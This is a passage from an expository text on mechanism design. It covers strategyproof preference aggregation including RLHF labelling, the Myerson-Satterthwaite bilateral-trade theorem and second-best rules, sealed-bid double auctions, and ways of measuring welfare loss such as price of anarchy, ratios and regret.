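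In the worst case, one player wants the whole cake and the other wants only 73% of it. The total is highest when the second player gets all of that 73% and the first gets the rest, which gives 1 + 0.27 = 1.27. But if the rule favoured players who want less, the first player would pretend to want less. The best truthful rule gives each player half of the cake, plus any part of the other half that the other player doesn't want. Here each gets half, and the total is 0.5 + 0.5/0.73, or about 1.18.

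### Labels for training AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems such as chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and label the better one, and developers train the system to give answers that people prefer. Labellers who disagree are in a similar position to voters, and one who wants the system to favour certain views can mislabel on purpose. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked how much welfare would be lost by preventing this.

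They first showed that labellers can manipulate existing methods that estimate each person's preferences and combine them. In their example, one labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so the system learns to give A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, the reported total for A falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. The system then learns to give B, and he gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. In a more extreme example, a single dishonest labeller reduces everyone's combined welfare to almost nothing.

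Preventing such lies altogether can reduce welfare just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, and more data does not raise this limit.

The proof turns an election into a training problem in which each candidate is an answer the system could give. Each labeller values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and all others at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either have a dictator or choose between only two answers.

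A dictator may love an answer that is worthless to the other labellers, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The system picks the dictator's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, when the other answer would have been worth almost k. A method that can give only two answers does even worse when all the labellers want something else. The proof extends the same bound to randomised methods by using the version of the theorem that allows for chance.

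Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeller's value for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and warmth. The 1/k bound holds even under this assumption, so to avoid it they also assume that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from their labels, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then trains the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights within those margins.

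Because the features are independent, the best system has each one turned fully up or fully down, depending on whether the median weight is positive or negative. This is in effect a majority vote between two options for each feature, so a labeller who wants more warmth can't get it by claiming to want less. If the weights were known exactly, the method would be strategyproof. Because of estimation errors, a labeller may still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes, provided that these cover the range of things the system might do.

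The system's welfare approaches the first best as the number of labellers grows, if the number of comparisons per labeller grows faster than the square of the number of labellers. This guarantee assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, which is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose seven in ten labellers give warmth a weight of 1 and the other three give it a weight of −5. The average is −0.8, so the system should turn warmth down, but the median is 1, so the system turns it up, however many labellers there are.

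Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, asked which ways of combining known preferences are truthful. They assumed that values are weighted sums of features, and treated the system's job as a series of choices between two answers. Holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof, because a labeller's vote on one choice doesn't affect the others. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, and developers can reproduce it with a single model that gives different answers in the right proportions.

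Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. If developers pool all the labels without tracking who gave them, and labellers always choose the answer they prefer, training amounts to a separate vote on each choice. This requires the training questions to resemble the questions the system later faces. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues found manipulable use estimates of how strongly each labeller feels, which gives labellers a reason to exaggerate.

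### Why the losses are so unequal

One reason is the range of preferences that people might have. The couple's rankings are public, so each person can lie about only one number. The residents all want the bus stop nearby. The 1/k bound covers settings where people may have any ranking, and its proof relies on cases where one answer is almost perfect for everyone but a truthful method cannot reliably choose it. This can't happen on a street, because if one location is almost perfect for every resident, they all live near it, and so the median is near it too.

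The losses also depend on how welfare is measured. With the same resident preferences, requiring truthfulness causes no loss if the designer wants to minimize the total distance, but it can double the longest distance if the designer wants to minimize that instead. The cake example would show no loss if welfare meant the amount of cake that goes to someone who wants it, because the truthful rule never wastes a wanted piece. The 7% loss arises because each player's satisfaction is the share they receive of what they wanted, so a slice is worth more to the player who wants less of the cake.

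The percentage loss also depends on whether the total includes the welfare people would have anyway. For comparison, Börgers and Postl worked out the second best for a public good that corresponds to the couple's compromise, with voluntary participation. The group should provide the good only when the values sum to more than 1.25, which is the $375 rule for the painted room in different units. They put the loss at 2.23%, whereas the housemates lost about 16%, because Börgers and Postl's total includes the welfare of 1 that the couple would get without ever compromising. If only the gain from compromising counts, 2.23% becomes about 16%, and the couple's own loss rises from 0.015% to about 0.1%.

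The starting point for measuring welfare also determines what random dictatorship can guarantee. If no answer is worth less than zero to anyone, drawing one of k labellers at random secures at least 1/k of the best total on average, because each labeller gets their favourite answer with probability 1/k. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure welfare against picking answers at random, so people can end up with less than zero, and random dictatorship no longer guarantees any share of the best total. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees, because the draw almost always picks someone from the majority.

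They found no such extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In each, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

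## Trade between one buyer and one seller: the second best worked out (1983)

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used payments to reach the first best, but only for groups whose members have to take part. In an ordinary sale, either side can walk away. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that a buyer and a seller with private values then generally cannot reach the first best, and works out the best they can do instead.

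### The theorem

One person owns a bicycle and another might buy it. The bicycle is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, so a sale creates a gain of b − s if b is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed the following:

- Each person knows only their own value, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both people want to maximise their average gain in money and do not mind risk.

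Under these assumptions, no mechanism can do all of these things at once:

- make honesty each person's best choice on average (Bayesian incentive compatibility)
- ensure that neither person, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part
- run without money from outside
- transfer the bicycle whenever the buyer values it more, and only then

By the revelation principle, this covers every way of bargaining, including haggling and sealed offers. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that it also covers bargaining that takes time, because if both sides discount the future at the same rate, trading later is equivalent to trading now with a lower probability. They see private information as a reason why strikes and long lawsuits happen even though both sides would do better to settle on the same terms at once.

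Whether trade can be fully efficient depends on how the two people's values are distributed. If the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest, any fixed price between the two gives efficient trade. Gaps between possible values can also help. Suppose the seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces only that trade. But if there is even a small probability density on all the values in between, no mechanism is fully efficient. Gaps do not always help, since the two-value example from Myerson's lecture still lost a little of the gain from trade. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two people's values are correlated.

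The uncertainty also has to be about values. If both values are public and the traders are unsure only about each other's impatience, they can trade immediately at a price between the two values.

The loss can be far larger if the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value. The classic case is George Akerlof's 1970 work on used cars. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to its seller, and is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. Trade is then always worthwhile. But at a price of $6,000, only sellers who value their cars below $6,000 will sell. Their cars are worth an average of $3,000 to them and $4,500 to the buyer, who would therefore overpay by $1,500 on average. The buyer would also overpay on average at any other positive price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other mechanism helps, so the second best is no trade at all.

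### Information rents

The proof starts with the gain that a truthful mechanism must leave the buyer. Let Q(b) be the chance that a buyer who reports b gets the bicycle, averaged over the seller's possible values. Let U(b) be the average gain of an honest buyer with value b.

1. Suppose a buyer with value b claims a lower value b′. He gets the bicycle as often as a buyer whose value really is b′ and pays the same on average, but the bicycle is worth b − b′ more to him. The lie therefore earns him U(b′) + (b − b′)Q(b′), and honesty is optimal only if U(b) is at least this much.
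2. In the same way, a buyer with value b′ must not gain by claiming b. Together, the two conditions give (b − b′)Q(b′) ≤ U(b) − U(b′) ≤ (b − b′)Q(b).
3. It follows that Q(b) is at least Q(b′). In a truthful mechanism, buyers with higher values must get the bicycle at least as often.
4. When b′ is very close to b, the left and right sides are almost equal, so U rises at the rate Q(b). If a is the lowest possible value, adding up these increases gives

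U(b) = U(a) + ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from a to b.

Economists call step 4 the envelope argument. The formula doesn't contain the payments, so the rule for when trade happens determines the average gain of every buyer type, except for the constant U(a), which can't be negative because of the participation constraint. The integral is the buyer's information rent, the amount he must gain so that he doesn't claim a lower value. By a similar argument, sellers with higher values must sell no more often than those with lower values, who need a rent so that they don't exaggerate their values.

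Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, measured in hundreds of dollars. If trade is always efficient, a buyer with value 0.8 gets the bicycle 80% of the time, and his rent is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, or $32. Trade with this buyer has an 80% chance of producing a gain that averages $40, so it also creates $32 on average. The buyer's rent equals the whole gain, which leaves nothing for the rent the seller also needs.

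### The budget condition

For other rules and other priors, the designer has to add up the rents of all types. Let G(b) be the probability that the buyer's value is below b, with density g(b), and let F(s) and f(s) be the same for the seller.

If a buyer with value b gets the bicycle more often, every buyer with a higher value needs a larger rent, because he could have claimed b. This adds (1 − G(b))/g(b) to the rents for each trade with a buyer of value b. Similarly, each trade with a seller of value s adds F(s)/f(s) to the rents of sellers with lower values. Correcting the values for these rents gives the buyer's virtual value and the seller's virtual cost:

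v(b) = b − (1 − G(b))/g(b)

c(s) = s + F(s)/f(s)

The gains from trade must cover all the rents. If q(s, b) is the probability of trade for each pair of values, this means that

the average of (v(b) − c(s)) × q(s, b) must be at least zero.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. If a rule meets this budget condition, and a buyer's chance of trading never falls as his value rises and a seller's never increases as hers does, then there are payments that make the rule truthful and voluntary. The designer first works out what each type of buyer should pay on average and what each type of seller should receive. The buyer then pays the seller the sum of these two figures minus a constant, chosen so that each person's average payment is right. However, the buyer may have to pay even when he doesn't get the bicycle.

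A budget that balances on average can therefore also balance in every case, which is impossible in general for efficient rules that must be strategyproof. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, extended the characterisation to any prior and found that both kinds of budget balance give the same second best.

When the buyer's value b and the seller's cost s are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, the virtual value is 2b − 1 and the virtual cost is 2s. A trade with a gain of x = b − s therefore changes the budget by 2x − 1, so it covers its rents only if x is at least 1/2. The budget condition holds only if the average gain per trade is at least 1/2. If the two trade whenever b exceeds s, the average gain is 1/3 and the condition fails.

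For other priors, the efficient rule falls short by

∫ (1 − G(t)) F(t) dt, with t running over the overlap of the two ranges.

The expression inside the integral is the probability that the seller's value is below t and the buyer's is above it. That probability is positive throughout the overlap, so the efficient rule always needs outside money, which proves the theorem.

### What efficient trade would cost

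The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule has the same shortfall. In its simplest form for a sale, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's, so an outsider has to add the entire gain from the trade, as with the painted room. When both values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the outsider adds $16.67 on average.

Ausubel and colleagues, building on work by Steven Williams, use this rule to prove the theorem another way. By the envelope argument, any efficient and truthful mechanism gives each type the same average gain as this rule, apart from a flat fee for each side. The fees can't exceed what the least eager buyer and seller expect to gain, or those two would stay out. If both ranges run from $0 to $100, a buyer with value $0 and a seller with value $100 gain nothing, so there can be no fees, and the outsider has to pay the full $16.67.

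Fees can cover more of the shortfall when the buyer is likely to value the bicycle more. Suppose his value is between $50 and $150, while the seller's is still between $0 and $100. Efficient trade creates a gain of about $52 on average. The buyer with the lowest possible value and the seller with the highest each expect to gain $12.50, so the fees can raise $25, and the subsidy is about $27. If the buyer's range starts at $100, the fees cover the whole shortfall, because he always values the bicycle at least as much as the seller does.

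### The second-best rule

Without a subsidy, the designer has to give up some worthwhile trades. The problem is to maximise the average of (b − s) × q(s, b) subject to the budget condition.

The standard method is to put a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each dollar of the budget. A possible trade then counts as b − s + λ(v(b) − c(s)), and the designer allows every trade for which this is positive. If λ is zero, all worthwhile trades happen and the budget falls short. Raising λ rules out the trades that cost the most in rents compared with what they add to welfare, until the budget balances. With α standing for λ/(1 + λ), people trade when

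b − α(1 − G(b))/g(b) > s + αF(s)/f(s).

This works directly if the virtual value rises with b and the virtual cost rises with s, as they do for many common distributions. Buyers with higher values then get the bicycle at least as often as those with lower values. For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite refer to methods Myerson had developed for auctions.

When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rule simplifies to trading when the gain b − s exceeds a fixed amount d = α/(1 + α). The budget condition requires the average gain among trades to be 1/2. That average is d + (1 − d)/3, so d = 1/4, which gives α = 1/3 and λ = 1/2.

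Trade then happens with probability 9/32, or 28% of the time, and the average gain per trade is 1/2. The second-best gains from trade are 9/64, compared with 1/6 in the first best, so the efficiency ratio is 27/32, or about 84%. The rule blocks 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but loses only about 16% of the gains, because the blocked trades are those with the smallest gains. Other priors can lead to larger losses, though Liu and colleagues proved that the second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains.

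The multiplier λ also measures how much a small outside subsidy would raise the gains from trade. Since λ is 1/2, the first dollar would raise them by about 50 cents, in addition to the dollar that the traders receive. Each further dollar adds less, and the full subsidy of $16.67 would add only $2.60 in total. If collecting a dollar in taxes destroys more than about 16 cents of welfare elsewhere, paying no subsidy is better than paying the full one.

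Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the trade and cares only about profit. In this case α is 1, and trade happens only if the gain is at least 1/2. The broker charges the buyer the lowest value he could have reported and still bought the bicycle, and pays the seller the highest value she could have reported and still sold it. If the buyer's value is $90 and the seller's is $20, the buyer pays $70, the seller receives $40 and the broker keeps $30. Trade happens one time in eight. The average gains from trade are half of those in the first best, and the broker takes half of them.

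### The painted room as a trade

Jack and Jill's decision about the $300 paint job is the same problem in a different form. Suppose Jack hires the painter and Jill buys a share from him. Jack also enjoys the paint, so his net cost is $300 minus his own value. This net cost corresponds to the seller's value, and Jill's value corresponds to the buyer's. The gain from the trade is her value minus his net cost, which equals the sum of their values minus $300.

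If Jack's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $300, so is his net cost. The results for the bicycle therefore apply, with $300 in place of 1. The gain must be at least a quarter of $300, or $75, so Jack and Jill should paint only if their values sum to at least $375. This is the rule badger gave for the room, and the payments also match.

If Jack values the paint at $200 and Jill at $150, the room stays unpainted and they miss out on a gain of $50. Such losses happen 22% of the time and lower their average gain by $7.81 from the first-best average of $50.

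Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had found a closely related impossibility result for public goods in 1979. They assumed that the efficient amount of the good changes smoothly with people's values, which isn't true of a yes-or-no decision such as painting a room or selling a bicycle.

### A sealed-bid game that reaches the second best

A buyer and a seller can reach the second best without reporting their values to a mediator. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a double auction with one buyer and one seller. Each writes down a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

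Both people have a reason to misstate their values. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, so that asks are spread evenly between 0.25 and about 0.92. A buyer with value b has to choose a bid p. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* derives the best bid by weighing the two effects of raising it by a tiny amount e:

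1. The higher bid wins some extra trades, with probability 1.5e. The price in these trades is about p, so each is worth b − p to the buyer.
2. It also raises the price by e/2 in all the trades that he would have won anyway. These have probability 1.5(p − 0.25).
3. At the best bid, the two effects cancel, so b − p = (p − 0.25)/2. This gives p = 2b/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for the seller shows that if buyers bid 2b/3 + 1/12, her best ask is 2s/3 + 1/4. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

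A buyer who values the bicycle at $90 bids about $68, and a seller who values it at $30 asks for $45, so they trade at about $57. If the buyer values it at $60 and the seller at $40, the buyer bids about $48 and the seller asks for about $52, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. People misstate their values by more when they are more likely to trade. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 bids $25 below that value, one who values it at $50 bids about $8 below, and one who values it at $25 bids the full $25, because no seller asks for less.

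The bid reaches the ask exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Trading only in those cases is the second-best rule, so no other voluntary game without a subsidy has an equilibrium with higher average gains. The bidding game for the painted room is the same game with $300 in place of 1.

Like Jack and Jill, the traders must sometimes give up a sale that both can see would benefit them. This happens with probability 7/32, when their offers reveal a gain that is positive but less than 1/4.

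### Worse equilibria of the same game

The double auction also has equilibria that leave the traders much worse off. Take any price X between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer bids X if his value is at least X, and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks for X if her value is at most X, and 1 otherwise. Neither can do better, given the other's strategy. The buyer knows that the seller will ask for either X or 1, so a bid between X and 1 would only raise the price he pays.

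In each of these equilibria, the average gain per trade is 1/2, as the budget condition requires, but the number of trades depends on X.

| Equilibrium | How often they trade | Average gain | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bids and asks | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Everyone uses a price of 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Everyone uses a price of 0.8 | 16% | 0.080 | 48% |
| Everyone uses a price of 0.95 | 5% | 0.024 | 14% |
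| Everyone uses a price of 1 | never | 0 | 0% |

In the painted room, a price of 0.5 corresponds to the vote in which both housemates must agree to pay $150.

In *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a 1987 working paper that led to their 1989 article on the game's equilibria, Leininger, Linhart and Radner found that fixed prices are only part of a very large set of equilibria when values are evenly spread. Some equilibria have smooth strategies like the linear one, while in others the strategies jump between a few prices. The equilibria range "from second-best to worthless". The three economists concluded that equilibrium theory gave no reason to recommend the game in practice, and called this a "strong indictment" of the theory of equilibrium with incomplete information as it then stood.

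Their objection is that the theory cannot predict which equilibrium people will play. Experiments can help with that. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, by Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter, reports eight experiments in which people's behaviour was closest to the linear equilibrium. But these results don't rule out the bad equilibria, and a designer who wants a guarantee needs rules under which every equilibrium is good enough.

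Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied games in which the price can be any fixed weighted average of the bid and the ask. They proved that these games have many equilibria for a class of priors, but that for almost all such priors the equilibria fall short of the best that a mechanism could achieve, so the double auction's success with evenly spread values is an exception.

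## Ways of measuring the loss, and how the choice changes the answer (1983 to 2026)

So far, the best mechanism has meant the one with the highest average total gain, but there are other definitions. Holmström and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six definitions of efficiency for groups whose members have private information. The definitions differ in when people judge a mechanism and in whether they compare it with every possible mechanism or only with those that incentives allow.

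### Before, between and after

People can judge a mechanism at three stages. Ex ante, nobody knows any type, not even their own. At the interim stage, each person knows only their own type. Ex post, everyone knows all the types.

The moment at which the loss is measured matters in the example from Myerson's lecture, where an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are the eager types. The best plan gives the eager side a $20 profit when the other side is reluctant. Myerson also describes plans that give the eager side less.

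| Eager side's profit from a reluctant partner | Chance that the two trade | Reluctant trader expects | Eager trader expects | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $31.25 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 |

Before learning whether they are reluctant (ex ante), both traders would choose the $20 plan, because each expects $16.67 from it, compared with $15 from the $0 plan. But a trader who already knows that he is reluctant expects to gain nothing from the $20 plan and prefers the $0 plan.

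No truthful plan is better for every type than any of these three, so all three are interim incentive efficient. At the interim stage, "second best" therefore refers to a set of mechanisms, and choosing one means deciding how much weight to give each type's dollars. Replacing the $20 plan with the $0 plan costs an eager trader $8.33 and gives a reluctant one $5. A planner should make the change only if a dollar for a reluctant trader counts for more than about $1.67 for an eager one. Maximising the average total weights all dollars equally and selects the $20 plan. Myerson's extension of John Nash's theory of bargaining selects the $0 plan, which has the lowest total of the three.

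*Necessity of Auctions for Redistributive Optimality* (2023) avoids choosing weights by looking for features that all interim Pareto optimal mechanisms share.

People may vote to replace an incentive-efficient rule. Efficiency requires only that no other incentive-compatible rule be better for every possible type, so the people actually present may all prefer a different rule. Holmström and Myerson gave an example in which everyone votes for the replacement. They called a rule durable if it would not be replaced in such a vote, and proved that some rules are both efficient and durable.

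An ex post efficient rule can still give everyone a lower expected payoff than another rule would. Suppose Jack and Jill have one ticket to an outdoor concert and cannot pay each other. In sunshine the ticket is worth $10 to Jack and $1 to Jill, and in rain the values are reversed. A rule that gives it to Jill in sunshine and to Jack in rain is ex post efficient, because in either weather neither can gain without the other losing. But if sun and rain are equally likely, each expects $0.50 under this rule, compared with $5 under the opposite one.

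*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) compares ex ante and ex post efficiency using weights on people's payoffs. An outcome is ex ante efficient only if a single set of weights justifies the choice in every state of the world, whereas ex post efficiency allows different weights in each state. A rule can randomize between two options without loss only if their weighted total payoffs are exactly equal, and one set of weights can rarely achieve that in many states. If the state varies continuously, then for almost all payoffs an ex ante efficient rule almost never uses lotteries.

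Arieli and colleagues apply this to dividing two objects without payments. The best truthful rule uses lotteries to learn how strongly people feel, so it is inefficient by the ex ante standard. The couple choosing a restaurant lost nothing by tossing a coin, because with equal weights their two favourites always tied.

### One loss in dollars and in percentages

Economists who measure the loss usually judge ex ante and count all dollars alike, but they can still report the same loss in very different ways. In the earlier bicycle sale, with both values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the seller's value averages $50, which counts towards total welfare but not towards the gains from trade.

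| | First best | Second best | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade | $16.67 | $14.06 | 15.6% |
| Total welfare, including the bicycle | $66.67 | $64.06 | 3.9% |

The loss is $2.60 in both rows. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 5/192, whether measured as the fall in gains from 1/6 to 9/64 or the fall in total welfare from 2/3 to 41/64.

The dollar loss is the figure to compare with the cost of a remedy. If an appraiser could discover both values, hiring one would be worthwhile only for less than $2.60 per pair of traders. The 15.6% measures how far the mechanism falls short in moving the bicycle to the person who values it more. The 3.9% measures how much worse off the two people are overall, counting the bicycle one of them already had.

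Changing the range of values in the example also affects each figure differently. If both values ran from $100 to $200, the loss would still be $2.60 and 15.6% of the gains, but only 1.6% of total welfare. If both ran from $0 to $1,000, the loss would be $26 and both percentages would be the same as in the original example.

A share of total welfare can look good when little has happened. If the bicycle never changed hands, the traders would still have 75% of first-best welfare. Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2016), in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give a conversion. If the gains make up a fraction c of first-best welfare, a mechanism that achieves a fraction x of that welfare achieves at least

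(x + c − 1)/c

of the gains. Here c is 1/4, so 90% of the welfare can mean as little as 60% of the gains.

The conversion gives no general guarantee because c can be tiny. Fei (2022), in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, notes that a guaranteed share of the gains implies a guaranteed share of welfare, but not the reverse. For example, *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that the best fixed price always secures a constant share of welfare but does not guarantee any constant share of the gains.

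### Averages and worst cases

The 84% of the gains that the second best achieves is an average over the types in one known prior. To get a result that holds across many markets, one can look for the lowest share a mechanism reaches in any of them. Computer scientists had long judged algorithms this way, by the smallest fraction of the optimum that they reach on any input. Hartline credits Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen with early work that brought the method to mechanism design. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou applied it to equilibria.

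Their measure became known as the price of anarchy, which Berger, Feldman and colleagues define in *Dynamic Inefficiency* as the ratio between the optimal outcome and the worst Nash equilibrium. Suppose drivers can choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on. In equilibrium everyone takes the short road, because it is never slower than the motorway. If half of them took the motorway, the average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is never higher than 4/3 in a large class of such traffic problems.

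The drivers have no private information, but bidders in an auction do. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, cite a 2023 proof by Jin and Lu that if bidders' values are independent, an auction in which the winner pays their own bid always achieves at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of first-best welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The 86% is for the worst-case distributions of values. Vickrey calculated that there is no loss when all bidders' values come from the same uniform distribution.

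A guarantee also depends on whether the worst case is taken over pairs of values or over priors. Over pairs of values, the second-best rule for the bicycle guarantees nothing, because it blocks any sale with a gain of less than $25. Over priors, with types averaged within each prior, the second best guarantees half of the gains. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, found that the corresponding figure for total welfare is about 88.8%. For any given prior, the same mechanism is best by either measure, but the prior that minimizes the share of gains need not minimize the share of welfare.

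Worst cases may be rare in practice. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* proposes a version of the price of anarchy that uses observed bids. It bounds the inefficiency directly, without first estimating the bidders' private values. On data from search-advertising auctions, this gave significantly better bounds than worst-case analysis.

### What to compare with what

A ratio also needs a benchmark. Studies of trade use at least three comparisons, which can give very different figures for the same bicycle.

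| Comparison | Source of the loss | Share of the gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Second best with first best | private information | 84% |
| A fixed price of $50 with second best | using a simple rule | 89% |
| Worst equilibrium of the double auction with first best | private information, the rules and bad luck in how people play | 0% |

In the double auction's worst equilibrium, the buyer and seller never trade.

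The second-best mechanism achieves 84% of the first-best gains. A fixed price of $50 achieves 89% of the second-best gains, and so 75% of the first-best gains. Hartline generally compares practical mechanisms with the second best, so that the ratio leaves out losses that no mechanism could avoid.

The random-proposer mechanism, in which a coin decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, does as well as the fixed price here. A buyer with value v offers v/2 and the seller accepts with probability v/2 on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives an average gain of 1/8, or $12.50. By symmetry, the average gain is the same when the seller proposes. The random-proposer mechanism achieves at least half of the second-best gains whatever the prior, but a fixed price has no such guarantee, and neither does any truthful mechanism whose rules cannot depend on the prior. Hartline calls this difference the revelation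 gap.

### Minimum, ratio and regret

Suppose a seller offers one object to one buyer, and knows only that the buyer's value lies between $1 and $h. She may pick her price at random. The goal in this example, which Hartline uses to compare standards, is revenue rather than welfare, and the benchmark is what she would earn if she knew the distribution of the buyer's value. She could try to do any of the following:

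- make her lowest possible average revenue as high as possible
- make her lowest share of the benchmark as high as possible
- make her largest regret, the dollar gap between the benchmark and her revenue, as small as possible

It is enough to consider buyers whose value v is certain. A seller who knew v would charge v, so the benchmark is v.

For the highest minimum, she charges $1. Every buyer accepts, but she might have earned $h.

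To get the best ratio, the seller charges $1 with probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln h) and otherwise draws a higher price p, up to h, with density ρ/p. A buyer with value v accepts every price up to v. The $1 price contributes ρ to average revenue, and each dollar of the range from $1 to v adds another ρ, because p × ρ/p = ρ. The total is ρv, which is the same share of the benchmark whatever the buyer's value.

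No rule guarantees more. Suppose the buyer's value is h with probability ρ and otherwise follows the density ρ/v below h. A fixed price p then earns, on average, a share

ρp(1/p − 1/h) + ρp/h = ρ

of the benchmark. Since every price achieves the same average share, no mixture of prices can have a higher one, and its lowest share can't exceed its average.

To minimize her regret, the seller draws a price p between h/e and h with density 1/p, where e is about 2.718. A buyer with value v above h/e pays v − h/e on average, so her regret is h/e. If the buyer's value is lower, she sells nothing and her regret is v.

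The table gives Hartline's formulas, with the figures for h = 100 in brackets.

| Rule chosen for | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 ($1) | 1/h (1%) | h − 1 ($99) |
| Best ratio | 1/(1 + ln h) ($0.18) | 1/(1 + ln h) (17.8%) | h − h/(1 + ln h) ($82.16) |
| Smallest regret | 0 ($0) | 0 (0%) | h/e ($36.79) |

From a buyer with value $10, the rules earn $1, $1.78 and $0, in the order of the table. From a buyer with value $100, they earn $1, $17.84 and $63.21. The minimum revenue depends on buyers from whom the seller can earn little, while the regret depends on those from whom it can lose the most.

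Hartline argues for the ratio when a mechanism has to work at every scale. If values can be arbitrarily small, every rule's minimum is zero, and if they can be arbitrarily large, regret has no limit. A ratio avoids both problems. He also compares it to commissions. Marketplaces and estate agents charge a percentage, so a seller deciding whether a convenient mechanism is worth using already thinks in percentages. But the guarantee can be weak, since the best ratio is under 7% when h is a million.

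He accepts the other standards where scale is limited. For instance, he cites work showing that regret is more informative than either alternative for combining forecasts.

### Where zero is

A weakness of ratios is that they change when the same amount is added to both the first best and the second best, which leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose the bicycle's buyer receives a $1,000 gift whether or not he buys. The gift doesn't change anyone's incentives, and the mechanism still loses $2.60 on average. But if the gift counts as part of the gains, the second best rises from 84% of the first best to 99.7%.

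Gonczarowski and Segev generalize the objection. People's choices, including choices between lotteries, determine their payoffs only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Adding a constant changes the ratio, so the ratio is meaningful only if the payoffs have a meaningful zero. Even in the traffic result, adding a 60-minute bridge crossing to every driver's trip lowers the ratio from 4/3 to 120/105, or about 1.14, although the congestion is the same.

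Hartline replies that the zero is the status quo, which means not allocating the object in an auction, earning nothing when the goal is revenue, and not trading in a sale. This works well for the bicycle, because no trade happens if either person walks away, and the participation constraint already uses that outcome as its baseline. It also explains why he measures trade by the gains rather than by total welfare.

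The payoff from the status quo may be private, as in the negotiations that *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies. That alone does not undermine the reply, since the seller's value for keeping the bicycle is also private and the prior is enough to calculate its average.

The reply is less convincing when people disagree about what the status quo is. In Myerson's example, the object is worth $40 on average to the person who values it at $0 or $80, and $60 to the one who values it at $20 or $100. The first best produces $75 on average whoever owns it. Suppose both claim to have inherited it, and a court tosses a coin, which produces $50 on average. If the first person was the rightful owner, the coin toss achieves 29% of the possible gains. If the second was, it loses value equal to 67% of the possible gains. If nobody would otherwise use the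 object, the coin toss achieves 67% of the first best.

Ownership also changes the second best. Myerson points out that if the second person owns the object, a price of $50 makes trade fully efficient, because the owner sells only if she values it at $20 and the other person buys only if he values it at $80.

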